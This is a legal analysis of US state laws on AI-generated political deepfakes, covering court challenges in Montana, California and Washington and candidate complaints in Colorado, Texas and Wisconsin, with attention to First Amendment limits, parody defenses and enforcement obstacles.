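The dispute that tested the law began with a complaint to a regulator instead of a private suit. Before the 2026 primary, a political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sent out mailers with altered pictures of candidates. Two showed candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins, according to Monforton and Schulman's (2026) *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, written on Bartel's behalf. A third showed a candidate holding a gas pump that spewed dollar bills, with the price given as an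 "Arm" and a "Leg". The flags and pins referred to bills the candidates had supported, and the pump to a vote to raise the gas tax.

Three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The commissioner wrote to Bartel on April 29 about a complaint dated April 20. Bartel could have faced a civil penalty for a first finding against him, a misdemeanor prosecution for a second and a felony prosecution for a third. He and the committee sued the state on May 6.

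The pictures show why the definition of a deepfake can matter. Nobody would mistake money pouring from a gas pump for a real event, but a candidate could easily have worn a pin or carried a flag. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reports that state senator Janet Ellis, the bill's main sponsor, defended it as a disclosure rule that did not stop anyone from sending such mailers. Bartel's lawyers replied that the government-written label was itself compelled speech.

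The day before the August 21 hearing, the commissioner promised to dismiss the complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* suggested that the state was trying to avoid a ruling on the law itself. AI Challenge Watch reports that Judge Susan Watters let the case continue and granted a preliminary injunction on September 16. She held that SB 25 restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint. She also held that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but that the law was not narrow enough.

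On February 9, 2026, a federal appeals court left Minnesota's 2023 deepfake ban enforceable without ruling that it is constitutional. The court refused to block the law while a challenge continued because state representative Mary Franson had waited 16 months after its passage to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

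### Would AB 730 and SB 5152 stand?

AB 730 avoids several of the faults that Mendez found in AB 2839. It lets only the depicted candidate sue, exempts parody without requiring a label, doesn't use the phrase "electoral prospects" and covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. Because it also requires clear and convincing proof of actual malice, a suit over a knowingly fabricated confession to a crime would look much like an ordinary defamation case.

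Washington could defend SB 5152 differently, as a disclosure rule for campaign advertising, because the law targets the sponsors of paid ads and allows any fake that carries a label. Courts have been more tolerant of such rules. The law doesn't mention electoral prospects either.

Both laws would probably still face strict scrutiny, because they apply only to speech about candidates. The state would then have to explain why defamation suits and fact-checking are not enough, and changing who can sue does not explain that. Neither law requires a candidate to prove actual harm before getting an injunction. Under AB 730, intent to deceive voters can be enough, even without intent to damage a reputation. Mendez held that an intent to "deceive and manipulate" does not by itself remove First Amendment protection.

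Injunctions are also vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A court order that stops speech before a final ruling is a prior restraint, which courts allow far less readily than damages after a trial. A judge could wait for a full trial before ordering anyone to take a video down, but the election would often be over by then.

Washington's law, SB 5152, has further problems. It lets a candidate win damages without proving actual malice, so a sponsor who honestly believed a consultant's video was real could be liable. *Sullivan* gives more protection to someone who defames a politician. The law also has no parody exemption, and it requires a label as large as the largest text in the ad, like the one Mendez said would ruin the joke.

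SB 25 shows that safeguards like these may not be enough. It has a parody exemption, a smaller label, a high standard of proof and private suits limited to candidates and their parties. California could argue that SB 25 differs because it also covers sponsors who merely "should have known" they were using a deepfake, and because it carries criminal penalties. But its definition requires an intent to injure a candidate's or party's reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter", which is close to the intent AB 730 requires. Watters ruled three days before Newsom signed the extension of AB 730.

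AB 730 is more likely than SB 5152 to survive a First Amendment challenge, especially in a damages suit over a fake that is also defamatory. It is most vulnerable where it gives candidates something defamation law does not, such as a quick injunction or the right to sue over a fake that shows them endorsing a tax increase.

AB 502, the 2026 rewrite of AB 2839, addresses Mendez's objections to suits by ordinary recipients, to the harm test and to labels on obvious parody. But it still regulates speech based on its content, bans serious fakes of opponents even when they are labeled, and lets people who do not appear in a fake sue over it.

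### The rulings do not bind private plaintiffs

All three injunctions are against state or local officials:

- In California, the order stops the attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the three named plaintiffs.
- In Hawaii, the order stops the state defendants from enforcing Act 191 and does not limit that protection to the people who sued.
- In Montana, the order protects only Bartel and his committee. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people outside the case. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the order cleared the way for the ads they planned for the general election.

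A candidate who sues on their own behalf is not one of these officials. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a Texas abortion law that private citizens enforced through lawsuits. It held that abortion providers could not block those suits by getting a federal injunction against state judges or court clerks. Someone sued under such a law can instead argue in their defense that the law is unconstitutional.

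A Montana candidate could therefore still sue another group under SB 25, and could probably even sue Bartel. The defendant would cite Watters's ruling, but a state judge would not have to follow it. In Hawaii, where the court held the whole law invalid, a candidate would have a much harder time persuading a judge to apply it. In California, the order names AB 2839 but not AB 502, so Kohls might have to return to court for protection from the new text.

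Candidates have also lost a way to make platforms act. AB 2655, another 2024 California law, would have required social media platforms to remove certain deepfakes of candidates after users reported them. Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He relied on Section 230 and did not reach the First Amendment arguments, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*. A candidate can still report a video under a platform's own rules.

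## What happened when candidates turned to these laws?

Several candidates took legal action over deepfakes in 2026, but the best-documented disputes went to regulators or prosecutors, or went no further than a lawyer's letter. The fullest ruling on a candidate's complaint came from a Colorado hearing officer, who found that a video of a state senator was inadequately labeled but exempt as parody.

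### Colorado: the senator as grocery cashier

In April 2026 the Colorado Senate debated whether to ask voters to let the state keep tax money it would otherwise have to refund. Republican senators called this a tax increase, and Cathy Kipp, a Democrat from Fort Collins, disagreed on the Senate floor. The Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to her remarks with a video, according to CBS News Colorado's *Colorado state lawmaker files complaint over a deepfake video*. Kipp had co-sponsored the bill that put the question on the November ballot as Proposition NN, and the institute was a leading opponent of the measure.

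The 45-second video came out in June. An AI-generated Kipp, working as a grocery cashier, refuses to give a customer their change and says harshly that management has decided to keep all change to fund education. A narrator then attacks Proposition NN while the narration appears in large type. A much smaller line reads, "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" It stays on screen for about three seconds.

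Kipp was running for re-election, so she could use Colorado's law on deepfakes of candidates even though the video was about a ballot measure. She complained to the secretary of state on August 5, the first day of the law's window, which opens 90 days before the general election. The law dated from 2024, but a spokesperson for the office said hers was the first complaint to arrive within the required period, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*. Kipp said it was wrong to use a deepfake of someone without their consent, but the law would have allowed the institute to run the same video without hers if it had carried the right label.

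Kipp used the administrative complaint process in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Enforcement* (2026), which is open to anyone. This was not a private suit, although CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) used the word "court". The secretary of state's Elections Division took up the case in September and argued it against the institute. Kipp would receive no damages even if the division won.

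The division said the institute had "failed to include the clear and conspicuous disclaimer required by law". The hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed that the line was too small and noted that it appeared only briefly, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). But the law exempts satire and parody without defining either, so Cowles had to decide whether the video qualified.

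The division argued that the video was political advocacy, not satire, and that it did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. The institute's lawyer, David Lane, answered that no reasonable person would think the events in the video were real. Cowles ruled that the video was parody and dismissed the complaint, which cannot be refiled.

The division's argument has two weaknesses. Political cartoons have always been both satire and advocacy, and a cashier who keeps the change is a recognizable joke about a senator who wants the state to keep refunds. Lane's argument is stronger, but a viewer could know that Kipp doesn't work in a grocery store and still think the harsh words were close to something she had said.

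After Cowles found parody, the faults in the label no longer mattered. Kipp would have faced the same exemption in court, though a judge would not have been bound by Cowles's reading of it. Cowles's ruling may not be final either. The deputy secretary of state can review a hearing officer's decision and is not bound by it, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Procedural Order Regarding AHO’s Initial Decision* in an unrelated 2024 case. Two other deepfake complaints were awaiting review in Colorado in late November.

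A suit over the same video would also have been difficult in other states. Under California's AB 730, Kipp would have had to overcome a similar parody exemption and prove the institute's intent. The video urged people to vote against a ballot measure, so she could hardly argue that it was meant to trick them into voting against her. She would instead have had to show that the institute intended to injure her reputation. In Washington, the label would not have protected the institute, but it could have argued that the video was not "realistic" or that posting it on its own social media accounts cost less than $1,000.

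### Texas: 30 days before what?

In September, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint about ads from Dan Patrick, the Republican incumbent. The state's law applies to AI-generated ads within 30 days of an election if the sponsor intends to influence the result. For the November 3 election, that period began on October 4, after Goodwin had complained about the ads, so it was unclear whether the law covered them.

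Walker reported that Goodwin argued the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Early voting in Texas begins about two weeks before election day, so her reading would open the window in the second half of September. It would protect the first people to vote for as long as it protects those who vote on the last day. But courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly, and "an election" more naturally means election day. Montana's legislature, by contrast, expressly tied its 60-day window to the start of voting.

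Patrick's campaign removed the ads without any ruling on the point. Goodwin's complaint may have contributed, or the campaign may have finished with the ads. A prosecutor would have had to decide whether to bring a case.

### Letters in Wisconsin and North Carolina

On September 30, less than five weeks before the election, Rebecca Cooke's lawyers sent Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter. They objected to a "pattern" of AI-generated videos that attributed false statements to her. They singled out an August video in which the fake Cooke said, among other things, that she wanted to give free healthcare to every "illegal alien". Cooke called the videos defamatory and threatened legal action (Epperson, 2026, *Cooke calls Van Orden’s AI deepfake videos defamatory, threatens legal action*).

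A cease-and-desist letter is a demand from a lawyer, and the recipient can ignore it. Van Orden answered Cooke's letter with another AI-generated video, in which a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yells "cease and desist".

Jessica Bichler, a Democrat challenging North Carolina state senator Michael Lee, sent a similar letter in August about his AI-generated ads. She had no deepfake law to invoke, so a lawsuit would have had to rely on defamation or another general claim.

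Such letters cost little and can help a later case. Someone who reposts a fake after receiving one will find it harder to claim they thought it was real, which matters wherever the candidate has to prove actual malice.

Walker also linked to a September dispute in the East Valley, the suburbs east of Phoenix, that could test Arizona's deepfake law. A candidate who sues under that law can normally win only a declaration.

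### Few signs of private suits

Walker's survey, published a month before the election, described a criminal complaint and two cease-and-desist letters. It did not mention any candidate who had sued, or won an injunction or damages, under section 20010 in California, section 29B.35.010 in Washington or any other deepfake law. The survey is weak evidence about the country as a whole because it was a news article, not a search of court records. A candidate could ask a county judge for an emergency order and settle within days, with little or no press coverage.

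State law explains part of the pattern, since Goodwin and Bichler had no private right of action under a deepfake law in their states. Kipp and the Montana candidates who complained about Dan Bartel's mailers did have that right, but they took their complaints to a regulator, probably because a regulator investigates at public expense.

### Delay, parody and publicity

The 2026 disputes give direct evidence of three difficulties, one of which is delay. Colorado's secretary of state took two weeks to decide to investigate Kipp's complaint and then had until September 18 to do so. Focal News reported the dismissal on November 25, three weeks after voters approved Proposition NN. In Montana, the Commissioner of Political Practices gave Bartel extra time, partly because deepfake law was so new. He did not ask for an official response until July 30, months after the complaints, according to *Declaration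 of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus* (Gallus, 2026).

Those are regulators' timetables. A court could be faster, since a judge can rule on an emergency request within days. But ruling that quickly leaves less time to decide whether a video is parody, the question that decided the Kipp case, and an order against lawful parody would be a serious mistake.

Time windows can also bar a claim, as Patrick could have argued in Texas. In Colorado, the institute released its video before the general-election window opened, and it was still online on August 24. The Elections Division pursued the case anyway, which suggests that it treated leaving a video online as distributing it. That reading would help candidates elsewhere, but Cowles dismissed the complaint on other grounds, so the case is weak authority for it.

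Parody was the most common defense. The institute won with it, Montana's commissioner accepted it for Bartel's mailers, and Patrick's campaign used it in public. Sponsors have a clear incentive to exaggerate, since a more absurd scene makes an ad easier to defend as parody. But Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that these ads can be effective even when viewers know they are fake. Laws that target deception do not cover that kind of influence, and a law that did would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

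A more realistic ad is harder to defend as parody, but its sponsor may have another defense if some of the statements in it are real. Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for US Senate in Texas, ran an ad that mixed real and inaccurate statements from his opponent, James Talarico. In a state with a definition like California's, the sponsor of such an ad could argue that, given the real statements, the fake ones did not leave viewers with a fundamentally different impression of the candidate, and the plaintiff would have to go through the ad line by line.

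Legal action also draws attention to the fake. Cooke's letter led to the duck video and to news stories that repeated what the fake Cooke had said. Kipp's complaint put the cashier video on television news. Coverage also tells voters that the footage is fake, so it may help the candidate overall. These disputes do not show which effect is larger.

### Obstacles these disputes did not test

The laws themselves and the way civil suits work create other obstacles. The targets of these disputes were easy to identify: a think tank, a lieutenant governor's campaign, a congressman, a state senator and a former legislator's committee. But many deepfakes will come from people who are harder to find.

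If the neighbor who faked Dana Holt's confession had used an anonymous account, Holt would have to ask a court to make the platform reveal his name. Courts often want evidence of a solid claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and this process could take up most of a 60-day window. If he lived in another state, he could argue that a court in Holt's state had no authority over him. If he lived abroad, he could probably ignore the court's order.

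Reposts are a similar problem, because an injunction against the person who made a video does not remove copies that other people have posted. In California, Holt could sue someone who reposted the video knowing it was fake, but not someone who thought it was real. In Washington, she could sue only an ad's sponsor. She would have to rely on the platforms' own rules to get the remaining copies removed.

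Damages are hard to prove because so many things affect a vote. If Holt won her election, the defendant would say that the video had done no harm. If she lost by 400 votes, she would need evidence that the video had changed about that many minds, and a poll taken afterwards would not be very convincing. A claim for general damages for harm to her reputation avoids some of this difficulty, since she would not have to show that she lost because of the video.

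Cost may discourage more candidates than any of these, especially in California and Washington, where a losing candidate may also have to pay the other side's lawyers. A candidate can be right about the label and still lose, as Kipp did.
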